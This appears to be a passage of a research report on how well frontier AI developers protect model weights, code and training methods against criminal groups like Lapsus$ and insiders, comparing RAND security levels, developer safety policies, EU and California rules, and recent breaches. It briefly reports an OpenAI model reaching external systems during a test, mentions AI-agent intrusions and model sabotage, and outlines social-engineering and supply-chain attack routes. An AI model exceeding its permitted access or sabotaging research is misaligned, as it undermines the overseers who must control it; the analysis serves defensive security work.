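| Credentials | A few bytes to a few kilobytes | Every employee and many programs | Enter other systems until somebody revokes them |
| Unreleased plans | Usually a few pages | Managers, product teams, some partners | Embarrass or extort the developer before the announcement |
| Algorithmic insights | From one sentence to a large body of code | Research and engineering teams | Train better or cheaper models, or sell the idea to someone who can |

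Source code, credentials and internal documents resemble what Lapsus$ took in 2022 much more than weights do. An ordinary employee's account may be enough to reach this material, and engineers don't need approval for each file they open.

Algorithmic insights are even harder to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training method, which may exist as code, as an internal document and in the heads of the people who devised it. A thief needs only one of these, and can copy the code, steal the document or get one of those people to talk. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but it can't do that with what its staff know, and it has to share a new method with the engineers who will apply it.

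Even the most valuable insights can be simple enough to explain in a conversation, as is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Experts at RAND's workshop said that such an insight could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so developers can't count on the "size defense" that helps protect weights.

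One recommendation is to divide sensitive research into compartments, so that few people know all of it. This makes each stolen account less useful to an intruder, but it also hinders researchers who need to combine ideas from different projects. Compartments also have a new weakness, because an internal AI assistant with broad access to the company's code might reveal one team's methods to an employee on another team, or to an intruder using that employee's account.

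A stolen insight is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because using it requires the computing power, data and expertise to train a model. As far as is known, Lapsus$ had none of these. But it could have sold the insight to better-equipped organisations, or published it, as it did with source code, for them to use. Some insights lose their value within weeks because other researchers discover the same thing.

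Stolen code and internal messages can also help an intruder get to the weights. The messages may show which servers hold the weights and who approves access, and code often contains forgotten passwords. A developer that accepts the loss of its code because the weights are safe may make a later attack on them easier.

### Research access and outside sites

The case for isolating weights is strongest when people only need to run a finished model, but researchers often need more access. RAND acknowledged that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals requires full access to the weights, so the software doesn't fit any of the restricted interfaces RAND proposed. Developers would have to rewrite those tools or move the work to isolated rooms.

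Until they do, some researchers' accounts can give access to weights that nobody else can reach. Those researchers are easy to identify if they publish papers about their work. SL2 also allows researchers to make extra copies on other servers, provided that the same protections cover each one. A thief needs to find only one copy that lacks those protections. SL3 forbids these extra copies and keeps the weights in a small number of central locations.

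Running a model for customers also creates copies of its weights. According to *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to scramble weights in a chip's memory, developers train models on tightly controlled machines but often serve them on other companies' infrastructure. The weights then stay in memory for long periods, in large blocks and a predictable order. Another customer's program on the same hardware, or someone with physical access to its connections, might be able to read them. Either attack would be far more technical than phoning a help desk.

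Cloud partners are a more familiar weakness, since Lapsus$ reached Okta through a contractor. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (the RSP is Anthropic's safety policy) argues that a team at Google or Amazon could get Claude's weights with support from executives there. Its best guess is that Anthropic's decision to also run Claude in Microsoft's data centres put the weights within reach of many attackers without a state's capabilities. That guess is based partly on Microsoft's reputation for security, so it justifies further investigation but isn't evidence that such a route exists.

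Anthropic says its partners have to match its own controls, including MFA, code review by several people, protection against insiders and approval for access. If they do, deceiving a support worker at a cloud company would bring an attacker about as close to the weights as deceiving one at Anthropic. RAND's SL3 is stricter on one point, because it allows developers to store weights with a cloud provider but doesn't allow any third-party service to access them. A developer that uses a cloud provider therefore has to make sure the provider's administrators can't read the weights.

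RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step in protecting weights. It keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the chip, which runs only approved code and releases only the model's answers. In 2024 RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for everyday use. The versions then available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks.

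Developers can also control more of the hardware themselves. Anthropic is building its own data centres, which should reduce its dependence on other companies' administrators. But it then has to guard the buildings and secure the machines itself, and it added goals for both to its roadmap in October 2026.

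## What do AI developers promise about criminals and insiders?

Anthropic is more precise than other leading developers about which attackers it aims to stop. It promises strong protection against criminal hackers, which would cover a group like Lapsus$, but since May 2025 it has excluded employees who can get access to the systems that handle model weights. The rules in the EU and California leave each company much of the choice about which attackers to defend against. Outsiders can often learn which controls a developer claims to have, but rarely whether those controls would stop an attack.

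AI developers make these promises in frontier safety policies, which set out the dangerous abilities a developer looks for in its models and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted such a policy.

### The attackers in Anthropic's standard

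Anthropic's main security requirements form its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. The number matches RAND's SL3, but the two schemes are separate. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It divides the possible thieves into two groups:

| In scope | Out of scope |
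|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | State programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |
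| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |

Anthropic's promise covers Lapsus$ on any reasonable reading. Anthropic sorts outside attackers mainly by type, so it doesn't have to decide whether ten people with cheap methods belong in OC2 or OC3. It excludes only a narrow set of non-state groups, and Lapsus$ wouldn't be among them because it lacked a state's resources and wasn't known to have any zero-days.

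Anthropic is vaguer about how well the protection has to work. The phrase "most attackers' attempts" could mean that most attackers never succeed, or only that most attempts fail. On the second reading, a developer could keep its promise and still lose its weights to a persistent attacker.

Anthropic says it excludes the strongest outside attackers because the model wouldn't make them much more dangerous. A state with its own weapons scientists, for example, gains little from an AI model that helps amateurs. But this reasoning only considers what the thief would do with the model. If one of the ten excluded groups sold the weights or posted them online, amateurs would get the unguarded copy that ASL-3 is supposed to keep from them.

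### The change of May 2025

Anthropic used to promise more about insiders. In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it promised to mitigate "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

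Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. It covers anyone who has continuous access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A junior engineer who can request access therefore qualifies, while a highly skilled hacker in customer support who can't is classed as a "basic" insider.

Anthropic therefore dropped its promise about the employees who could steal most easily, while keeping it for those who would find theft hardest. One practical argument for this is that systems are very difficult to defend against the people who run them. But RAND's SL3 covers insiders with sensitive access, so readers who treat ASL-3 as equivalent to SL3 will overestimate what Anthropic has promised.

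In the policy's changelog, Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- A catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons would require many people to have an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, meaning a way of prompting a model that reliably defeats its safeguards, is more likely to bring this about than theft.
- Few employees could steal the weights, so they don't add much to the risk.
- The main danger from models that can do AI research is sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't depend on theft.

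The argument that theft matters little compared with jailbreaks is equally a reason not to worry about criminal hackers, whom Anthropic kept in scope. It also fits poorly with the company's stated reason for protecting weights. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that stolen weights could give an attacker the "persistent and unfettered access" central to the threat it feared. Anthropic aims to repair its safeguards within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, but it has no way to repair the safeguards on a stolen copy.

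The argument about small numbers is better, but its strength depends on how many employees have access. Suppose each employee with access has a one in 1,000 chance each year of agreeing to sell it. With 50 such employees, the chance that at least one agrees in a given year is about 5%. With 500, it is about 39%. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and a group that advertises for insiders, as Lapsus$ did, might raise the actual chance.

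The timing looks suspicious, because the change removed a requirement just before Anthropic had to meet it. Anthropic may have realised that it would fall short, or it may have thought harder about the threat as the deadline approached. It announced and explained the change, but called it "a minor revision" to a footnote. That description is hard to accept, because whether the promise covers a bribed researcher depends on that footnote.

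### An employee whom Lapsus$ bribes or deceives

The definitions in version 2.2 suggest the following classification:

| What happens | Employee without access to the weights | Employee who has or can request access |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal the employee's login | In scope, as a criminal attack | In scope, as a criminal attack |
| Hackers deceive the employee into helping | In scope, as a criminal attack | Probably in scope, as a criminal attack |
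| Hackers bribe the employee | In scope, as a basic insider | Out of scope, as a sophisticated insider |
| A state's agents bribe the employee | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider doesn't mention intent. An employee who approves a false request in good faith isn't an insider in the usual sense, but Anthropic could argue that the risk still comes from someone with access. That reading would make the exclusion much broader, since deceiving employees was one of the main methods Lapsus$ used.

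Even on the narrower reading, whether the promise applies can depend on an employee's intent. Suppose someone uses a researcher's account to request access to the weights, a colleague approves, and the person starts copying the file out of the company. Anthropic had promised strong protection against this theft if the researcher had lost control of the account, but none if the researcher had sold the login for $20,000. The access records could look the same in both cases.

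The controls don't depend on this distinction, because a second person has to approve the request in either case. Anthropic also allows only approved programs to run on its devices, which should stop a bribed employee from installing an unapproved remote-control program. Microsoft found that some of Lapsus$'s insiders had installed such programs. In 2024 Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights as bait for intruders. A researcher might recognise the fakes, but an outsider using the researcher's login probably wouldn't.

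The exclusion changes what Anthropic has to show before it releases a model. Under version 2.2, it had to show that its defences were good enough against everyone in scope. That didn't include a researcher working for criminals, so Anthropic could put off dealing with a failed test of that case.

Staff at other companies are harder to classify. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include teams at Anthropic's cloud partners, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Administrators at those companies who can reach the weights are out of scope if Anthropic counts them as insiders, but in scope if it counts them as corporate spies. The same doubt would apply to staff at a support contractor like Sitel if they had such access.

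### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps the promise to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. It doesn't restore the older wording on insiders, so the exclusion presumably still stands.

Anthropic now distinguishes between what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do:

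| If a model could... | Recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams couldn't use theft to cause a catastrophe | ASL-3 protections or better; expects to meet the recommendation |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more kinds of use |
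| Automate or greatly speed up AI research | Roughly SL4, and controls on malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive | Ambitious security research, and central records of AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour |

Lapsus$ was a fairly small team, so the recommendation for today's models covers it. The last row covers the insiders whom Anthropic excluded in 2025, but as something for the industry to deal with later. Anthropic says it cannot, on its own, commit to the industry recommendations. It argues that if careful developers paused to meet them while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

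This worry is reasonable for expensive measures such as isolated networks, but it is a weaker excuse for not promising protection against bribed researchers, because checks on staff cost far less than pausing a model. Anthropic does plan some of this work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for the central records, which are partly for detecting insiders. But the roadmap's targets are public goals, not commitments, and Anthropic writes there that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

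Version 2.2 required Anthropic to delete a model's weights if it could neither meet ASL-3 nor find adequate interim measures. Anthropic now commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors can show that they have the risk under control, though it remains free to pause in others.

Anthropic also found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and about which attackers. The Lapsus$ record partly supports this, because a list that required MFA without saying which kind would have accepted the text-message codes the group intercepted. However, a developer can more easily persuade itself that an argument is strong than that a missing control exists. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic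 promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

### What other developers promise

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published policies of their own, which differ in whether they name an attacker at all:

| Policy | Attackers | RAND's levels | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | No list of who is in or out of scope | Not used | Models that reach a "High" level of dangerous capability |
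| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Those that the chosen RAND level implies | Roughly SL2 to SL4, depending on the capability | Model weights |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hackers in general | Not used | Models that Meta considers high-risk or critical |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | A "motivated non-state actor" | Not used | Critical information about its models |

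xAI's aim plainly covers Lapsus$, and it is an ambitious one, since a motivated non-state actor could also be a rich criminal syndicate. An employee who sells access is arguably a non-state actor too, but the phrase leaves that open.

Google DeepMind's approach is the easiest to compare with RAND's tiers, and it has the same weakness at the boundary between OC2 and OC3. The company recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and reserves the higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, so a developer that met only this recommendation for a model with dangerous biological knowledge might have no programme for detecting employees who take bribes. Google's actual security may well be better than this minimum.

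OpenAI ties security controls to capability. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a "High" rating for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement triggers them, but OpenAI had not yet specified what a "Critical" rating would require. An internal group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company's leaders to reject the group's advice, overseen by a board committee. Outsiders can see who decides, but not whether the company is preparing for teenagers with stolen passwords or for a foreign intelligence service.

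eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework and tightening network access and permissions across its research systems after one of its unreleased models reached external systems during a test. The next version may therefore focus more on containing models than on keeping criminals out.

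All these policies focus on the models. Anthropic says its wider security programme also covers customer data and other intellectual property, but ASL-3 applies only to weights. A group could therefore copy a developer's source code and research notes, the theft closest to what Lapsus$ did in 2022, without showing that the developer had broken its main security promise.

### What the EU and California require

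The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to give them adequate cybersecurity protection. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that signs this chapter must define a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences should protect against. The goal must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, so a signatory can't leave out either group in RAND's OC3. But the Code doesn't specify how skilled those attackers are or how often the defences have to succeed.

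The Code's list of security measures suggests that a goal covering only "basic" insiders is not enough, though a developer might argue that it is, since they are insiders too. The list includes background checks on employees and contractors who have access to unreleased weights or might reasonably obtain it, which is almost exactly the group that Anthropic excluded. A signatory that doesn't adopt a listed measure must adopt another that serves the same purpose.

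California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, which must include how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". Developers therefore have to address insiders, but the law doesn't set a standard for how well they must stop them. According to Anthropic's summary, the law also protects whistleblowers and makes developers liable to fines if they break their frameworks' commitments.

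This gives developers a reason to be careful about what they put in the framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan. OpenAI (2026) followed in May with a framework covering both the Californian and the European rules. Both companies keep these documents separate from their voluntary policies. If a developer made a promise about criminals only in its voluntary policy, breaking it might not lead to a fine under SB 53.

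The two sets of rules differ most in what they require after a theft. Under the European Code, a signatory should report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it. SB 53 allows 15 days for a "critical safety incident", but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a group copied a model and posted it online, this provision would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt. Anthropic (2026) proposes legislation that would treat any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical incident, whether or not anyone was hurt.

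### Promises about results and promises about controls

A developer can promise a result, such as that criminals won't get the weights, or it can promise particular controls. A promised control can be in place and still not stop the attacker, as happened with MFA at several of Lapsus$'s victims. A promised result addresses the outcome that matters, but years without a known theft may only mean that no competent attacker has tried, or that the developer didn't notice a theft.

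The promises in Anthropic's policies include both kinds, and each needs a different check:

| Promise | Kind | How an outsider with access could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong protection against criminal groups | Result | Hire skilled testers to attempt a theft |
| A second person approves each request for the weights | Control | Compare a sample of requests with the approvals |
| 5–10% of employees work on security | Control | Count them |
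| A strong argument that theft won't cause a catastrophe | Argument | Read the full argument and test its evidence |

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, which met its target. Lapsus$ would have been more interested in the exceptions to Anthropic's controls. The company said it was working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" but didn't say how many there were. An outsider could learn more about the risk from that number than from the size of the security team, because an attacker needs only one exception that leads somewhere useful.

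Version 2.2 required Anthropic to plan for suitable tests: independent checks of its threat model, an audit of whether a sample of controls worked in practice, and simulated attacks by outside experts. Anthropic later reported that auditors had suggested important improvements to the design of its controls. That is a good sign, but customers and regulators would learn more from the results of the simulated attacks.

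### What an outsider can check

Developers have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers. An independent reviewer can see the details and publish a judgement without revealing them. Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and discloses where it has removed information. It must obtain an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

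These reviews may reveal little about criminals and insiders. Anthropic requires the reviewers to have expertise in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, but it doesn't require any of them to have broken into a company network. It also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it has followed the policy, but the check covers procedures, not results. For example, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without learning whether its help desk would reset an employee's MFA for a stranger.

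At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports and can report violations anonymously, and the board receives updates every quarter. This helps guard against a developer misdescribing its own controls, but it works less well for weaknesses that nobody inside has noticed.

Other industries have dealt with the same problem. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It identified four necessary elements: a capable body in charge, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less and left more gaps.

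By this test, the voluntary policies are weakest on verification and enforcement, because the developer usually chooses the inspector and decides how to respond to a bad result. SB 53 adds enforcement but lets the developer write most of its own requirements. The European Code has firmer requirements, is backed by a regulator, and includes independent security reviews as a method of verification. But each signatory still defines its own Security Goal.

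Mitch and colleagues compared four ways of governing AI security:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | How well it spares industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | Poorly |
| Approval for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Moderately |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Well |
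| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Well |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements and partly reflect protection against states, which only the first approach is likely to achieve. Stopping a group like Lapsus$ requires less. The relevant defences are well known and comparatively cheap, and the main uncertainty is whether a developer has applied them everywhere. Even the industry-run certification scheme the researchers outline would include regular outside audits and a public register of companies that pass. An auditor could phone the help desk, offer a contractor money for a login, and try to approve a request for the weights from a borrowed account. Publishing whether a developer passed those three tests would give the public better evidence of its protection against criminals and insiders than any of the developers' present promises.

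## What have breaches and insider cases at AI developers shown?

Since 2023, intruders with modest means have reached AI developers' internal messages, customer lists, salary records and perhaps some training methods. None of the confirmed break-ins reached a frontier developer's closed weights, meaning those it keeps to itself. This pattern fits the view that breaking in takes few resources and copying the weights is hard. But it supports that view only weakly, because none of these intruders is known to have tried for the weights, and developers seldom announce a breach that nobody else has found.

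Seven cases are documented well enough to compare: five outside intrusions and two prosecutions of employees. The attacker's identity is often unknown, so the tiers are based mainly on which of RAND's reference teams could have carried out the operation.

### Staff messages at OpenAI

By April 2023, a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and obtained details about the company's technologies. OpenAI told its staff that month but not the public, who learned of the breach from the New York Times about 15 months later (Fortune, 2024). The hacker apparently had no link to a foreign government, which suggests an operation no higher than OC3. It could have been much lower, since how the hacker got in isn't public.

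Staff messages are a good place to look for algorithmic insights, but nobody has said publicly whether this hacker found anything a competitor could use.

### A text message to a supplier

OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure traffic on the website where software developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. The attack on Mixpanel began with a fraudulent text message, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025). Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had exported a dataset, and gave OpenAI a copy of it on 25 November.

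OpenAI told the public the next day. Its notice, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), says the dataset may have held names, email addresses, approximate locations, account numbers, and details of customers' browsers. The attacker got no passwords, access keys, payment details or conversations. Three weeks later, OpenAI corrected the notice to say that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, such as people who had written to its help centre.

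An OC1 attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could send a deceptive text message, though finding and exporting the right dataset may have taken somewhat more skill. Mixpanel had more than 11,000 corporate customers, so the attacker may not have been interested in OpenAI.

The stolen data was of limited use against OpenAI itself. OpenAI warned that it could make phishing messages more convincing, but the people in the data were mostly customers rather than employees. As with Okta in 2022, the supplier knew about the intrusion well before its client could see what had been taken. OpenAI waited 16 days for the data, while Okta had waited two months for a summary. OpenAI then stopped using Mixpanel and began stricter reviews of its other suppliers.

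### A poisoned package and the breach at Mercor

Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion, hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It confirmed a breach at the end of March 2026. The attack started several steps away from Mercor, as The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes:

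1. A group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and obtained the credentials of someone who maintained LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI models.
2. With those credentials, it published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 27 March.
3. Any computer that installed and ran one of them sent its passwords, cloud keys and other credentials to the attackers.

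The malicious versions stayed online for roughly 40 minutes. LiteLLM has about 97 million downloads a month, or about 90,000 in an average 40 minutes, although many of those would have been older, clean versions. The attack resembled an identity attack in that it began with somebody else's credentials and produced more of them, but it didn't require deceiving a Mercor employee.

The amount of data stolen is much less certain than the breach itself. Someone using the Lapsus$ name offered about four terabytes of alleged Mercor data for sale, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video and other files. Those figures come from the sellers and from a lawsuit against Mercor, not from a published investigation. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected but did not answer specific questions about the hackers' claims (Nolan,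 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The sellers published samples that appeared to include Slack data and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

AI developers were most worried about their training methods being exposed. *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), a WIRED article, reported that Meta had paused its projects with Mercor indefinitely and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data. A custom dataset can reveal which skills a developer is trying to teach a model, and how. The Next Web suggested that data selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies might all have leaked. No developer had confirmed such a loss when these reports appeared, and WIRED said it was unclear whether the data would help a competitor much.

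If methods did leak, an attacker got some secrets from several developers at once through a company that none of them controlled. Even a developer that doesn't share its weights with a supplier has to reveal something about what it wants when it orders training data.

### Was it Lapsus$?

The Mercor breach probably shouldn't be counted as an attack by the original Lapsus$. Allan Liska, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future, looked at the sale posts and told WIRED, "There is absolutely nothing that connects this to the original Lapsus$." Many criminal groups now borrow the name, as Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters did in 2025. According to Nolan, researchers at another security company, Wiz, believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$ and with ransomware groups.

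Both could be right, since the people now called Lapsus$ may not be the people who broke into Nvidia. Mercor's statement points to LiteLLM, which suggests that the intruder was TeamPCP or somebody who had bought access from it. The Lapsus$ name is evidence only of what the seller wanted buyers to believe.

TeamPCP is a more useful comparison than the disputed name because it had many of the original group's traits. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Australian police arrested two alleged members, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026. The younger man had said in interviews that he earned about $20,000 in total from his work with TeamPCP. He also said he had stopped just before the LiteLLM attack, though it is in his interest to say so.

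The police called the group a "sophisticated cybercrime syndicate", which would suggest the middle of OC3. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, described a community of individually skilled people with no single operator in charge. Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido told KrebsOnSecurity that the group didn't fit the usual categories of state, organised crime or ideological group. He said such attackers leave evidence everywhere and take risks a professional would refuse. These descriptions make the group as hard to place between OC2 and OC3 as Lapsus$ was.

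TeamPCP also held a cheap contest to enlist other attackers. In May 2026, after the source code of its self-spreading program appeared online, it offered $1,000 to whoever used that code to carry out the largest attack on software packages. It scored contestants by how many downloads their corrupted packages received, and said it would buy any valuable access they gained. The $1,000 prize equals the entire budget of an OC1 operation.

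OC2 fits the Mercor breach better because the attack was untargeted. The malicious package could infect anyone who installed it. There is no sign that the breach gave the attackers access to any model weights, so it doesn't contradict the low score that RAND's experts gave OC2 for attacks through vendors.

The LiteLLM attack does expose a gap in the method, however. RAND's experts judged one operation against one target, whereas this was one operation against thousands. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. If each had only a 0.1% chance, independently of the others, of holding something valuable about frontier AI, the chance that at least one did would be about 92%.

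### A near miss at OpenAI

Four days after the LiteLLM attack, someone corrupted Axios, another popular software component. An automated process that OpenAI used to prepare its Mac apps for release downloaded and ran the malicious version. The process had access to the certificate Macs use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI. An attacker with that certificate could pass off malware as ChatGPT, much as criminals used certificates stolen from Nvidia to disguise malware.

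OpenAI concluded in *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) that the attackers probably didn't obtain the certificate, partly because of when the malicious code ran and when the process loaded the certificate. OpenAI replaced it anyway, and found no evidence that anyone had reached its systems, customer data or intellectual property. The certificate's safety seems to have depended to some extent on the order of steps in an automated job rather than on a barrier to theft.

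OpenAI blamed a configuration mistake. The process fetched whatever version was current instead of one that staff had chosen in advance, and it had no minimum waiting period for new releases. This is easy to correct. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the code-hosting site GitHub introduced a three-day delay for one of its automatic updating tools in July 2026. The malicious LiteLLM versions were online for about a hundredth of that time.

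OpenAI didn't name the attacker, and a state could have been responsible. The incident is therefore evidence about OpenAI's defences but not about what weak attackers can do.

### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, founded the company. The agents exploited flaws in outside software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), citing a Washington Post report.

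Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had seen a limited amount of internal information from its IT, sales and human resources systems. It said they had not reached any model weights, source code or conversations with Claude. Abdullahi (2026) adds in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the exposed data included contact and account details for some customers.

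The two companies mostly agree on what happened. They disagree about how serious it was and whether Cathedral should have done it:

| Question | Cathedral's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How much did it matter? | The flaws had implications for national security | Cathedral exaggerated those implications |
| How well did Anthropic respond? | Agents found a way in within 12 hours | Monitoring caught part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff blocked the access that day |
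| Was the test legitimate? | It followed the standards for security research | It broke the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws |

Anthropic's claim about its monitoring is good news if accurate, because an attacker who has only a day can't copy much through a slow connection. But by Anthropic's account, the monitoring caught only "part" of the activity. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anybody else had exploited the flaws, which is weaker than evidence that nobody had.

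A group like Lapsus$ could use the stolen salary records and job offers to help decide whom to bribe, and the Slack messages and meeting transcripts to make calls to the help desk more convincing.

Anthropic says the agents didn't reach the weights, but they might have been able to. Researchers who want to prove that a system can be breached often don't need to go further once they are inside, and doing so would have put Cathedral at greater legal risk. A criminal might have kept going until Anthropic cut off access.

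The tier is also hard to judge, because the twelve hours, though well within the time allowed for OC2 or even OC1, don't include the work of building the agents, and the cost isn't public. Unlike Lapsus$'s identity attacks, this one depended on flaws in software. It does support a more general point from Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, who said of the case that connecting outside applications to a company's systems is a huge problem for everyone.

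### The employee who allegedly copied files

In March 2024 a US grand jury indicted Linwei Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets from Google. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* alleges that Ding took confidential information about AI technology while secretly working for two Chinese companies.

According to the indictment, Ding moved the material from Google's network to a personal account. That requires no hacking, no false identity and almost no money, but it still counts as OC3, RAND's tier for insiders. The charges concern Google's confidential technology rather than model weights, which would have been a much larger file to transfer.

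A company that failed to stop an employee from copying sensitive documents to a private account would presumably also fail to stop an outsider using that employee's stolen login, at least until the employee noticed. The indictment can't show how often this happens, but the method it describes works equally well for a spy, a bribed engineer and a thief.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind a television. Police arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, on 9 October, and OpenAI fired the engineer. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports the accusations in the criminal complaint:

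- Cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near the room about half a dozen times in September, although Alfozan had no authority to use it.
- Alfozan had used a workplace tool to make several enquiries about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.
- After finding the device, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which recorded Alfozan coming in and looking behind the television.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting spoken communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and a fine of $250,000 (凤凰网, *OpenAI会议室窃听案*, 2026). The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on who planted the device.

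Nobody has charged Alfozan with spying. In October, prosecutors told the court that he had frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, and the judge, Alex Tse, ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Tse saw "no spy story" in the case at that point.

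The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that the investigation isn't over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The complaint doesn't explain what anyone meant to do with the recordings.

The case can't be firmly assigned to a tier because the motive is unknown. An employee acting alone would be an OC3 insider, while one working for a government might be part of an OC4 operation, although the device, the room and the risk to OpenAI would be the same in both cases.

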